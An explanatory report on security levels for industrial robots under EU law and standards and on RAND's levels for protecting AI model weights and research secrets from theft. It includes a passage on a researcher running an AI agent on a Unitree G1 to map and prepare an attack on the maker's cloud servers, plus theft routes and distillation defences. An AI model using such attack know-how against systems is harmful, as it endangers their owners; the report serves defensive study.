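The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to Phoenix Contact's *Safety meets security*. Under the regulation, connecting a machine to another device, directly or over the internet, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software, whether legitimate or not. The regulation's term "corruption" means an accidental or unauthorised change to a machine's data that could make it dangerous.

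Traxler (2026), of the safety company Pilz, points out that the regulation never uses the term "industrial security", although it covers malicious attempts by third parties. Makers must guard only against reasonably foreseeable attempts, but the regulation doesn't specify which attackers they should foresee. Someone scanning the internet for default passwords is surely foreseeable, a state that spends a year attacking one warehouse probably isn't, and a criminal group could be either. Stein and Sonnenburg (2025) report in *Von der Schwachstelle zur Norm* that the European Commission plans to explain the terms in a guide by January 2027.

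The Cyber Resilience Act protects the data in a product as well as the people near it. As adopted, it has required makers to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and it applies in full from 11 December 2027. It requires security appropriate to the risks but does not specify a level such as SL 1 or SL 2.

### The levels in EN 50742

On 5 October 2026, IBF Solutions reported that the national standards bodies were voting on the final draft of EN 50742. Even a quick approval would leave manufacturers little time before the Machinery Regulation applies. DGUV's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026) states that the harmonised standards are still in preparation and that the German accident insurers' test bodies are testing machines against the December 2025 draft in the meantime. The following description is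 also based on that draft, and the published standard may differ.

The draft gives makers two routes. On route A, the maker assigns each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL), from SRSL 0 for isolated functions to SRSL 3. Above SRSL 0, the level depends on how likely an attack is to succeed, which the draft calls the attack potential, and on whether the resulting injury would heal.

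| Attack potential | Lowest SRSL if the harm is irreversible | Lowest SRSL if the harm is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 |
| Significant | 3 | 2 |
| Critical | 3 | 3 |

"Attack potential" means almost the opposite in the Common Criteria. There, a High attack potential means that an attack takes great effort, whereas in the draft, a critical attack potential means that an attack is almost certain to occur. According to KANBrief (2025), a German newsletter on safety standards, EN 50742 should be as compatible as possible with the Common Criteria and IEC 62443. But an assessor who copied a rating from a Common Criteria report into the EN 50742 table would get the wrong result.

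The draft suggests working out the attack potential from the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure. Designers are not allowed to consider how likely anyone is to target the machine, and DGUV includes this rule in its checklist. The maker of the warehouse robot therefore cannot argue that nobody would bother to attack a warehouse. The rule excludes motivation, the hardest of the four attributes in IEC 62443 to judge, but keeps the attacker's skill.

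The function that limits the warehouse robot's arm speed would probably need SRSL 3, because an attacker might reach it through the internet and could cause a permanent injury. At SRSL 1, the controller has to check at start-up that its software is intact. A checksum, which is a number calculated from the file, is enough for this. It reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who replaces the file may be able to replace the checksum too. From SRSL 2, the controller also has to verify where new software comes from. SRSL 3 adds cryptographic checks during operation and a secure start-up process.

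Protection against physical tampering does not increase with the level. From SRSL 1 to SRSL 3, the draft requires only that tampering leave a trace, such as a broken seal. This may be enough in a warehouse where a technician inspects every robot, but in a hotel lobby, a robot that had been tampered with could work among guests for days before anyone looked at the seal.

Route B uses IEC 62443 and sets the same levels for every machine. In the usual order of the seven headings, they are (2,2,2,0,1,1,2). Confidentiality is 0 because the standard deals only with safety, so a robot could send out camera images of its surroundings and still comply.

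A machine that complies through route B has not reached SL 2 as a whole, or even under the four headings marked 2, because CENELEC selects only 12 of the 51 base requirements for systems and applies them only to safety functions. For components, it selects 19.

The illustrative target for the warehouse robot's controller was (3,3,3,1,3,2,2), which is higher than route B under every heading except availability. An owner who expects a criminal group therefore has to ask for more than EN 50742 requires. DGUV likewise regards its own test as covering only the minimum requirements, so it awards no separate mark for it.

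### What makers claim

In July 2026, the German robot maker KUKA (2026) announced that it was the first in its industry to achieve SL 2 certification under part 4-2 of IEC 62443. The certificate covers the iiQKA.OS2 operating system together with the KR C5 controller. A second announcement, *KUKA Becomes First to Achieve Security Level 2 Certification for Robotics Industry* (2026), describes the SL 2 attacker much as the standard does. Neither announcement names the certification body.

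According to the July announcement, the "robot system" has the certificate, but part 4-2 applies to components. Besides the controller, a working robot cell contains a gripper, a network, other computers and perhaps a camera, and someone has to configure them all. SL 2 is therefore only the controller's capability level, and the cell's achieved level may be lower.

The claim also does not cover every KUKA robot. KUKA's *iiQKA.OS2 and ISO 10218:2025* explains that the company is introducing the new system in stages, beginning with small robots and low payloads. A buyer should therefore check that the certificate names the controller and software version on offer.

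KUKA also says that the system already meets the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. This may be true, but SL 2 does not prove it, because an industrial level cannot replace the requirements of either law. EN 50742 was also still a draft when KUKA made the statement, so the Machinery Regulation's rules on corruption had no finished standard.

In *Data security and customer resilience*, the Danish maker Universal Robots announces certification at maturity level 2 under part 4-1 of IEC 62443, which covers how a company develops its products. Universal Robots' *Cyber Security Management Certificate* names Teradyne Robotics A/S as the holder. The certificate is a good reason to expect the developers to consider threats and handle reported flaws in an orderly way. But it does not grade any robot, so a buyer cannot compare it with KUKA's SL 2.

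A claim of compliance with ISO 10218-1 may not include a security level. In February 2026 the testing company SGS confirmed that the CR 30H arms from the Chinese maker DOBOT met the standard's cybersecurity requirements. The assessment covered threat modelling, access control, communication, configuration, ports and updates, according to SGS's *DOBOT’s CR 30H Series Achieves ISO 10218-1:2025 Cybersecurity Compliance* (2026). SGS did not specify in the announcement which attacker the arms should withstand. It also helped DOBOT identify risks and improve the design, so it was partly assessing the results of its own advice.

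Some claims cover an even smaller part of a robot. UL Solutions, another testing company, certified EtherCAT for SL 2. Many machines use this network technology to connect controllers and motors. ProcessOnline's *EtherCAT certified cybersecure to IEC 62443* (2026) refers to "IEC 62443/CRA requirements for Security Level 2", although the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has no such level. A robot that uses EtherCAT could still have a default password on its maintenance account.

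### The Unitree G1 on the workbench

Few humanoid robots are certified, but researchers have examined some models on sale. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) assessed the G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree, which has 43 moving joints, cameras, microphones and a connection to the maker's cloud servers. He took the robot apart, studied the files and programs in its storage, observed its network connections while it was running, and analysed how it encrypts its settings.

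The G1 has several defences, some of which Mayoral-Vilches calls sophisticated. Its outer shell hides the electronics, a central program starts and supervises the other programs, and two layers of encryption protect the configuration files.

However, the encryption used fixed keys, which allowed the researcher to decrypt configuration files away from the robot. The draft of EN 50742 recommends state-of-the-art algorithms, but even a strong algorithm gives little protection if an attacker can recover a key that never changes. Reading these files does not by itself give an attacker control of the robot, but it can show them where to look next.

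The robot also kept connections open to outside servers and sent them data, including sound, images and the state of its motors. Mayoral-Vilches found that it did this without notifying users or asking for their explicit consent. For a robot in a laboratory or a home, this may matter more than the encryption flaw, because the data leave the building during normal use.

In a further experiment, he ran an AI agent on the robot to map the maker's cloud servers and prepare an attack on them. He wanted to show that a robot can be a starting point for attacks as well as a target. This matters for zones and conduits because an owner who treats the robot as the only asset at risk may let it connect to everything else.

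The study covers one robot model at one point in time, and Unitree may have changed the software since September 2025. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, and argues that robots need AI-based defences, so he has a stake in the subject. His observations about the keys and the connections do not depend on that argument, and they fit older findings. By 2020, according to his report, researchers had classified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robots, and makers left newly found flaws unfixed for several years on average.

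### Scoring humanoids by attacks and defences

Surve and colleagues took a broader approach. They searched four databases for research on robot security published between 2015 and 2025, found 530 papers and selected 89. From these they collected 39 kinds of attack and 35 kinds of defence, which they sorted into seven layers: the physical robot, its sensors, data processing, the software that passes messages between programs, decision-making, applications, and interaction with people.

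They then arranged 39 attacks and 35 defences in a matrix of 1,365 cells, each pairing one attack with one defence. An assessor can use it to see which attacks a robot's defences address and which they leave unaddressed. For instance, comparing several sensors may expose a false distance reading but does not protect against a stolen password. The score gives more weight to attacks that carry more risk. To test the method, the researchers used Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs.

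The robots Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit scored between 39.9 and 79.5 per cent. The researchers call these scores security maturity levels, which are unrelated to the maturity levels in IEC 62443.

The scores are useful for comparing robots and finding gaps, but they cannot be read as security levels. They are averages, and a security level depends on the easiest attack that still works. Suppose for simplicity that all 39 attacks counted equally. A robot that blocked 31 of them would score 79.5 per cent, but if one of the other eight needed only a default password, the robot would not withstand even an SL 2 attacker. A robot with a lower score might be safer from such attackers if exploiting any of its gaps required a laboratory.

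The list of attacks also reflects what researchers chose to study. Varying the weights at random can show whether a score is stable, but it doesn't account for attacks that nobody has published. The review found no publicly known major attack on a humanoid. This is weak evidence of safety, since few humanoids were in use and their owners may not have noticed an intrusion.

Surve and colleagues found tested countermeasures for several attacks on sensors, but few for attacks that exploit how people and robots interact, such as those using hidden voice commands or misplaced trust. This finding is probably more useful to a buyer than the percentages. The researchers recommend combining defences across the layers, with authenticated messages, checks on sensor data before the robot plans a movement, and hard limits in the controller.

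### Which attackers could have got in

Neither study grades its findings by attacker. The grades in the following table are inferred from the published descriptions, and another assessor could reasonably move most of them by one step. The first three rows cover the G1, and the rest cover attacks from the research literature, which may not work on any particular humanoid.

| Weakness | Weakest attacker who could probably use it | Approximate grade |
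|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption keys | A specialist with a robot to examine; after publication, someone who can follow the findings | SL 3 or OC2 at first, then SL 2 or OC1 |
| Data sent to outside servers | Whoever runs the servers, or can compel or break into the company that does | None for the operator; depends on the servers for anyone else |
| Robot used as a base for attacks | Someone who already controls the robot and has suitable software | SL 2 or SL 3; OC2 |
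| Internal messages accepted without authentication | Anyone who reaches the robot's network with ready-made tools | SL 2; OC1 |
| Voice commands that people cannot hear | A technically skilled person nearby | SL 2 or SL 3; OC2 |
| False distance readings | A hobbyist for crude interference; a specialist for precise false shapes | SL 2 to SL 3; OC1 to OC3 |
| Altered built-in software | A specialist with access to the robot; a large team if the attack goes through a supplier | SL 3 to SL 4; OC2 to OC4 |

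The grade of the encryption flaw fell when the flaw was published, although the robot hadn't changed. Discovering the flaw took specialised knowledge and a G1 to take apart, but exploiting it after publication takes much less. A maker that accepts a weakness because only an expert could discover it is assuming that no expert will publish it.

Internal messages without authentication are a more urgent problem for most owners, since even a weakly motivated attacker could exploit them. The SL 2 features KUKA claims for its controller should address this if the installer switches them on. An SL 2 certificate would not show how well the controller would resist Mayoral-Vilches, because a specialist who studies one model in a laboratory is at least an SL 3 attacker.

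The G1's outgoing data do not fit the attacker scale well, because the company that receives them does not have to break in. A higher level for user authentication would not help, and neither would EN 50742, which does not cover confidentiality. The owner has to treat the maker's servers as a separate zone, ask what the robot sends there and why, and block all other traffic with a gateway. It is best to try this before buying a fleet, because some functions may stop working when the robot cannot reach those servers.

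## Applying the levels to AI models and research secrets

Theft of the warehouse robot's learned model would lose its maker some business, but someone who steals a leading AI developer's model can also run it without the safeguards that stop it from helping with, say, a cyberattack. The thief also avoids the cost of training the model, which is nearly all the expense. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, which is about 750 words.

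Weights are easier to protect than most of a developer's other secrets. They fill terabytes, so a thief has to move a lot of data, and few employees need to read them directly.

The weight levels, SL1 to SL5, cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. They leave out poisoned training data, sabotage and outages, which RAND considers important but outside its subject. In the industrial vector, a weight level sets the value for confidentiality and leaves most of the others unset. EN 50742, which applies to machines, does the reverse and leaves confidentiality unset.

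A breach in April 2026 fell into this gap. Contractors at companies that label data for the AI developer Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several of its models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They could use that model for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report. Nobody reached the weights, and a security level for weights would not describe how well the company guards against this kind of unauthorized access.

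### How RAND built the weight levels

RAND began with a list of 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some are routine, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others include bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, reading the signals that leak from a running computer, and an armed break-in. Most are listed because someone has used them in a real attack. A few are listed because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to appear soon, or because several experts knew of secret cases.

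Of the 32 experts, fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had worked at such companies before. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half therefore knew from experience how an AI company works, which probably kept the lists realistic. But outsiders now use the levels to grade AI companies, and many of the people who shaped the levels had worked for those companies.

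The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack was for each class of attacker, OC1 to OC5, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security, roughly SL1. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. Where a class contains different kinds of attacker, as OC3 does, the score is for the one best able to carry out that attack.

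RAND then placed each safeguard in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. For example, if a way of eavesdropping scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, the safeguard against it would go in SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4, OC5 or both. A company that has never planned for attacks by states may have no defence against any of these eight.

The rule is cautious, since a score of 2 adds a safeguard just as a score of 5 does. It also provides a stated reason for putting a safeguard at one level and not the next, which the industrial catalogue lacks. But the scores are less exact than they look, because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion and not a mathematical average.

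The experts largely agreed about hacking in the narrow sense but agreed little about buildings, suppliers and spies, which fewer people have studied. They differed most on leaked signals and on attackers with a large stock of unknown flaws. They mostly agreed that nobody could be sure about attacks specific to AI.

The rule determines the level at which each safeguard starts, but nobody tested whether the SL3 safeguards together would stop a real OC3 operation. RAND revised the lists with the experts to account for combined attacks and failed defences, and it presents each list as an estimated minimum. A developer could implement every item and still be vulnerable to a new attack, or could reach the same protection by other means.

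### The five weight levels

Each level includes the safeguards of every level below it. The wording of the definitions becomes more careful towards the top.

| Weight level | What the system should do | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateurs (OC1) | Regular updates, a second proof of identity at login, access only for those who need it |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a managed store, a log of every sensitive action |
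| SL3 | Likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading state attackers (OC4) | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, weights encrypted even during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network, constant supervision of anyone near them, eight independent layers |

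Even for SL5, the top level, RAND says only that a developer could plausibly claim to stop most of the largest state operations.

At SL1, a developer is better off buying standard security products, because a home-made system is likely to add more flaws than it removes. SL2 mostly means applying the same good practices without gaps. The developer has to know where every copy of the weights is, because an attacker could use one forgotten copy on a laptop to get around all the other protections.

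Unlike the lower levels, SL3 assumes the attacker may be an employee or know of an unfixed flaw. The measures against disloyal staff also work against outsiders, since a criminal using a stolen login appears in the system as an employee. Researchers run experiments on the model through a program that returns the results but never the weights.

At SL4, the developer no longer relies on software to enforce the most important rules. One of the main additions is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology too immature for production.

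The upper levels get their strength from independent layers. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of defeating any one layer, the chance of defeating two is 1 in 100, four is 1 in 10,000, and eight is 1 in 100 million. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker can defeat them by bribing that person.

### How the questions change

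The table rephrases some of RAND's safeguards as questions for an AI developer. As the security level rises, the questions shift from computers to people, suppliers and buildings.

| Level | People | Suppliers | Buildings | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Do new employees learn the basics of security? | Does anyone check a program's reputation before using it? | Are the weights in a proper data centre? | Does the company review its own security? |
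| SL2 | Does everyone take regular training? Do drills show who ignores it? | Does anyone review the suppliers' security? | Do guards keep strangers out and log visitors? | Do outsiders review the security and receive rewards for finding flaws? |
| SL3 | Does more than one person have to approve access to the weights? Would anyone notice a disloyal employee? | Are the suppliers as secure as the company? | Do guards search for intruders and hidden devices? | Has a first-rate outside team tried to break in, with access to the design and the code? |
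| SL4 | Does the company test employees' integrity? Has it vetted its investors? | Has someone audited the source code on the hardware? | Do phones stay away from the machines? Can anyone eavesdrop on them? | Do testers who know how intelligence agencies work keep trying to take the weights out? |
| SL5 | Does someone supervise every visit to the weights? Do key people have personal protection? | Does every program and part come from the company or an extremely reliable source? | Do guards inspect every device? Could leaked signals reveal the weights? | Does the company search for unknown flaws in everything it depends on? |

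SL1 and SL2 mostly involve patching and passwords, which a competent security team can handle alone. From SL3 up, the team needs managers to tell researchers that they may no longer open the files they work on. SL4 also involves the company's owners, because an investor can demand information that a hacker would have to steal. SL5 depends partly on the government, because its benchmark is protection equivalent to the American rules for top-secret intelligence, and a private company cannot grant security clearances.

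Strength in one column does not make up for weakness in another. A thief who can bribe a technician does not need to break the encryption. A developer that claims SL4 because of its hardware should therefore be able to show that its personnel security is equally strong.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about two of the measures, one of which was limiting how many people have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A good interface eases this conflict by letting people use a model without being able to copy it, so they add less risk.

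The other was a limit on how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. Both camps have a case, because the time a theft takes depends on how low the limit is. Stealing a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days at 1 megabyte per second. At 10 kilobytes per second, it would take more than six years, and someone would probably notice.

A limit of 10 kilobytes per second allows only about 1,700 words per second. If customers receive their answers at 50 words per second, the connection can serve 34 of them at once. A public service needs thousands of such connections, and a thief who controlled 1,000 machines could steal the model in a little over two days. The limit is therefore more useful for copies in storage or research, which have no customers, than for copies in public use.

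Neither kind of limit stops a rival from imitating the model through its answers. In distillation, the rival collects many answers and trains another model on them. This counts as mimicry of the weights, so a weight level should cover it, but isolating the storage does not prevent it. To protect its newer Fable 5 model, Anthropic has another model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrase and shorten some of the intermediate text that would be most useful to an imitator. In the company's tests, this made the copies clearly worse at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the defence as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion.

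### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A limit of 10 kilobytes per second would delay a one-page description of a new training method by less than a second. An employee could also memorise the page and repeat it to an outsider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems.

These insights are worth stealing. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance, a reduction by a factor of nearly three each year (2^(12/8)). A developer that kept a year's worth of such methods secret could train an equally good model with about a third of its rivals' computing power, and would lose that advantage if the methods leaked. Unlike a stolen model, which gives the thief one system, a stolen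 method can improve every system the thief builds afterwards.

The 2026 report follows the procedure of the earlier one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with 20 experts, identified 44 ways insights can leak, and defined five insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Even OC1 attackers can exploit mistakes by a developer's staff, and many leaks involve no malice. For example, a researcher might reveal too much in a conference talk or leave a diagram on a screen where a visitor can see it.

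Model weights can be kept in one guarded place, but research insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The main safeguard for insights is therefore compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people know all of it.

| Insight level | What it asks of the developer |
|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Ordinary good security, with the first divisions between groups at ISL2 |
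| ISL3 | Formal grades of secrecy for information, a programme against insiders, divided networks, checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated premises shielded against eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, suppliers who each know only a part, limits on researchers' travel and communication |

Unlike a locked server room, compartmentalisation can stop researchers from sharing useful findings. At a high insight level, a team struggling to train models faster may never hear that another team has found a way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply at ISL4 and ISL5 than at the corresponding weight levels, because the restrictions affect everyone's daily work. They leave it to each developer to judge which insights justify these restrictions.

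A developer can choose different security levels for its model weights and its research secrets. The report gives the example of a developer that chooses SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its research secrets because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. Protecting research secrets more strictly than weights makes little sense, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them.

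Much the same applies to scientific results that an AI system produces. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports a December 2026 warning from the American National Security Agency that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Such a discovery may fit on a few pages, so a spy who wants it has no reason to steal terabytes of weights. The security level of the developer's weights would therefore be a poor guide to whether those pages are safe.

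### What level 5 would take

In 2024 RAND stated that SL5 was not yet possible, because nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using existing products and standard industry methods. Its list for SL5 therefore includes measures that do not exist yet, although it avoids any that would need new scientific research.

A draft standard for SL5, with a target date of 2028 or 2029, appeared in 2026. It calls for an isolated network, physical limits on outgoing data and vetted staff. All three correspond to parts of RAND's benchmark, which requires the weights to be cut off from the outside world and most communication to be disabled in hardware. Under its rules, even people allowed into the room could not carry out large amounts of data.

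The hardest models to protect are the ones customers use. RAND exempts production use from complete isolation, because a model that nobody outside can reach earns no money. The copies in use are therefore the obvious target. To protect them, RAND proposes keeping the weights in a sealed device that accepts questions and returns answers but has no command for reading the weights. Banks have long used devices of this kind to protect encryption keys. But a key is tiny, and a leading model needs many powerful processors working together, so the device would have to be more like a sealed room full of computers.

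Isolation also makes mistakes harder to repair. When a production system fails at an ordinary company, an engineer can connect a laptop and look for the fault. At SL5, nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even if customers are waiting. The benchmark also includes encryption keys that nobody can recover, so if a key is lost, whatever it protected is lost too.

Suppliers are another obstacle. The benchmark calls for hardware and software from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source, but no AI developer makes all its own chips, cables and cooling equipment. Somebody has to decide which suppliers count as reliable and keep checking them for as long as the equipment is in use.

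Developers have little time for all this. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on an effective altruism forum, estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. At that pace, a developer starting from nothing in 2026 would finish in 2031, two years after the later of the draft's dates. An earlier start or parallel work could close the gap. RAND recommends that developers who expect to need several levels within a few years begin the slowest measures before they complete the lower levels.

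### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's summary, two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how both developers protect themselves, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

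*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of AI companies' internal models, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Security at that level should stop a criminal gang, but a standard operation by a capable state has a good chance of success.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because most of the questions in the table above are about things an outsider cannot see. An assessor without access may grade a company too low by missing a safeguard it keeps secret, or too high by missing a forgotten copy of the weights. The objection therefore casts doubt on the exact grade without suggesting that the true grade is higher.

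It also makes little difference to the main conclusion, because Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 agrees with it. The report describes sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several unknown flaws in one attack, as "out of scope" for the company's protections. It adds that no leading developer can withstand such attackers. The remaining dispute is whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below, and nobody, including the company, has put it at SL4.

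The August report lists ten safeguards for the weights, which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, physical security keys, and a fresh login every hour for cloud administrators. These safeguards come from several of RAND's levels. Physical keys belong to SL2 and approval by several people to SL3, while limits on outgoing data first appear at SL4, where hardware has to enforce them. A developer can therefore have some SL4 measures without being near SL4. The public version also withholds caveats on six of the ten safeguards without identifying which six, so an outsider cannot tell how complete any of them is.

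The company expects its task to become harder because it rents more computers from more providers, some with weaker security than others. It has also made its models harder to misuse through the normal service, for example by checking customers more strictly, which makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

Both companies are recruiting people who know the attackers. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). This fits SL4, for which RAND recommends specific experience with intelligence agencies. But a few experienced people cannot replace the isolated storage and special hardware that the level also requires.

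### What the developers have promised

Developers publish safety frameworks that tie security measures to what their models can do. Anthropic's framework uses its own AI Safety Levels (ASL), and ASL-3 is easy to mistake for weight level SL3. Both address criminal groups. SL3 also covers insiders, but ASL-3 excludes all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state has compromised. Before Anthropic changed a footnote in May 2025, ASL-3 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A company can therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which is consistent with the grades in the Financial Times.

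In 2026 Anthropic also changed its commitments. Its earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates the measures it recommends for the whole industry from those Anthropic plans to take itself. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on several developers and one of them cannot remove it alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, keeps the industry-wide recommendations in a separate section and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

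Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers directly to RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The recommendations were for the whole field, and the company made its own adoption depend partly on what other developers did. OpenAI's 2025 framework described security controls in the company's own terms, without specifying a security level for model weights.

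None of these frameworks promised SL5, and even the SL4 recommendation applied only if the developer found a particular capability in its own model. What a company has committed to therefore depends on the attacker it names, the event that triggers the commitment, and any condition about competitors.

### Should companies reach level 5, and who should pay?

People who want much stronger security argue that a theft would mostly harm others. If a state stole a model that is good at finding flaws in software, the developer would lose some of its lead, but hospitals and power companies would suffer the attacks. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies were capable of much more and "should frankly be required" to do it (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI,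 Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

The main argument against better security is that it could slow the development of models. Rosen, who supports better security, accepts this, since it would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can see. A developer that took these steps alone might fall behind a less careful competitor. Spies could then steal the competitor's model, which might be the better one, and the public would have gained little from the careful developer's precautions.

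This is a good argument against relying on volunteers, but a weak one against a rule for everyone. If every leading developer had to meet the same level, none would lose ground to the others by complying. The rule would still slow them down relative to developers in other countries, who would not be bound by it. But the speed gained by skipping the rule would be of little use if a foreign rival copied the model.

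The experts RAND consulted ranged from those who thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker to those who thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either extreme is right, money spent on SL5 is wasted. The experts disagree so widely partly because governments keep the best evidence secret, and a company deciding on a billion-dollar data centre cannot resolve the question by itself.

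Another objection is that a thief would gain little from stealing a restricted model if models that anyone can download were generally as capable. RAND excludes downloadable models from its levels, because guarding one copy is pointless once the weights are public. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* considers one such model, GLM 5.3, as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. That is one person's opinion, and even a lead of a few months could matter for a model that finds unknown flaws. Still, the objection is a reason to reserve SL5 for models well ahead of anything public, instead of applying it to every model a company owns.

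The case for the companies paying for security is that they own the models and profit from them. Most of the measures up to SL3 are like the locks a warehouse owner pays for. They protect valuable property against criminals and disloyal staff, and other large companies already pay for similar measures.

The case for public money is stronger at SL4 and SL5, where developers are defending themselves against foreign intelligence services. Governments, rather than companies, usually pay for defence against foreign states, as with air defence. Developers also need some help that they cannot buy. Mehta reports that Rosen wants the American government to give developers classified threat assessments and access to specialised expertise. In both its report on weights and its report on insights, RAND expects the highest levels to need support from the national security community.

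*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* recommends a public-private partnership but acknowledges that government help has its own risks. A state that vets researchers can decide who may work on AI, and foreign scientists would probably be the first to lose their jobs. Guarding the building would also put the state in a good position to take the models and research secrets inside. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, but warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic organisations.

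Developers could reasonably pay for the measures up to SL3 and most of SL4, under a rule that binds every developer. The state would provide what only it can, such as clearances and warnings about particular attackers, and an independent body would monitor how the state uses its access. Subsidies for the rest are harder to justify while the companies can raise billions for new data centres.

Those data centres make the decision urgent. A developer can tighten its passwords in a week, but adding shielding, isolated networks and special hardware to a finished building may be too expensive. A developer that might need SL5 in 2029 has to design the building for that level years earlier, before anyone knows whether the models inside will be worth a top-priority operation.

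## Checking a claimed level

Anthropic disputed its grade because the assessors had no access to its internal systems. Like the assessors, people who buy industrial equipment often cannot see the evidence behind a supplier's claim that a product meets SL 2.

The claim is incomplete unless the supplier also states what kind of level it is, which of the seven foundational requirements it covers, which configuration it applies to and who checked the claim. The table gives possible answers for a robot controller.

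| Question | Useful answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a target, capability or achieved level? | Capability level under part 4-2 | "The robot is SL 2" |
| Which requirements does it cover? | A list under all seven headings, with reasons for any that do not apply | "All relevant requirements" |
| In which configuration? | Model, software version and the settings needed for SL 2 | "Our current product range" |
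| Who checked it? | A named laboratory, with the date and certificate number | "Developed in line with IEC 62443" |

KUKA's announcements, for example, leave out the certification body.

Configuration is easy to overlook. A controller with a capability of SL 2 can still arrive with individual accounts switched off. The buyer needs the supplier's instructions for reaching SL 2, and the installer has to follow them.

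ISASecure describes three ways to find out whether a component meets SL 2. The buyer can trust the supplier, set up a team to test every component, or buy only components that an independent body has certified. Few warehouse owners could afford their own testing team. But an owner who has to trust the supplier can still ask for its test results for each requirement, which the supplier should have if it did the work.

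In January 2025 IEC published a common method for evaluating components against part 4-2, with criteria for each requirement at each level. IEC lists certification bodies, suppliers and owners among the possible evaluators, so a supplier can follow the method correctly while evaluating its own product. IEC does not attest that products conform, so buyers should be suspicious of a claim that IEC certified one.

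### What ISASecure assessors examine

ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Component Security Assurance* (2019) describes the ISASecure scheme, which the institute, an industry consortium, runs. A supplier applies to a laboratory accredited for both testing and certifying products. According to ISASecure's *Component Security Assurance (CSA) Certification*, the assessment has four parts:

1. The assessors check that the supplier has a secure development process that complies with part 4-1.
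2. They examine the records this process produced for the component, such as its threat model and test results.
3. They check that the component has the security functions required at its level, such as individual accounts at SL 2.
4. They scan the component for known vulnerabilities.

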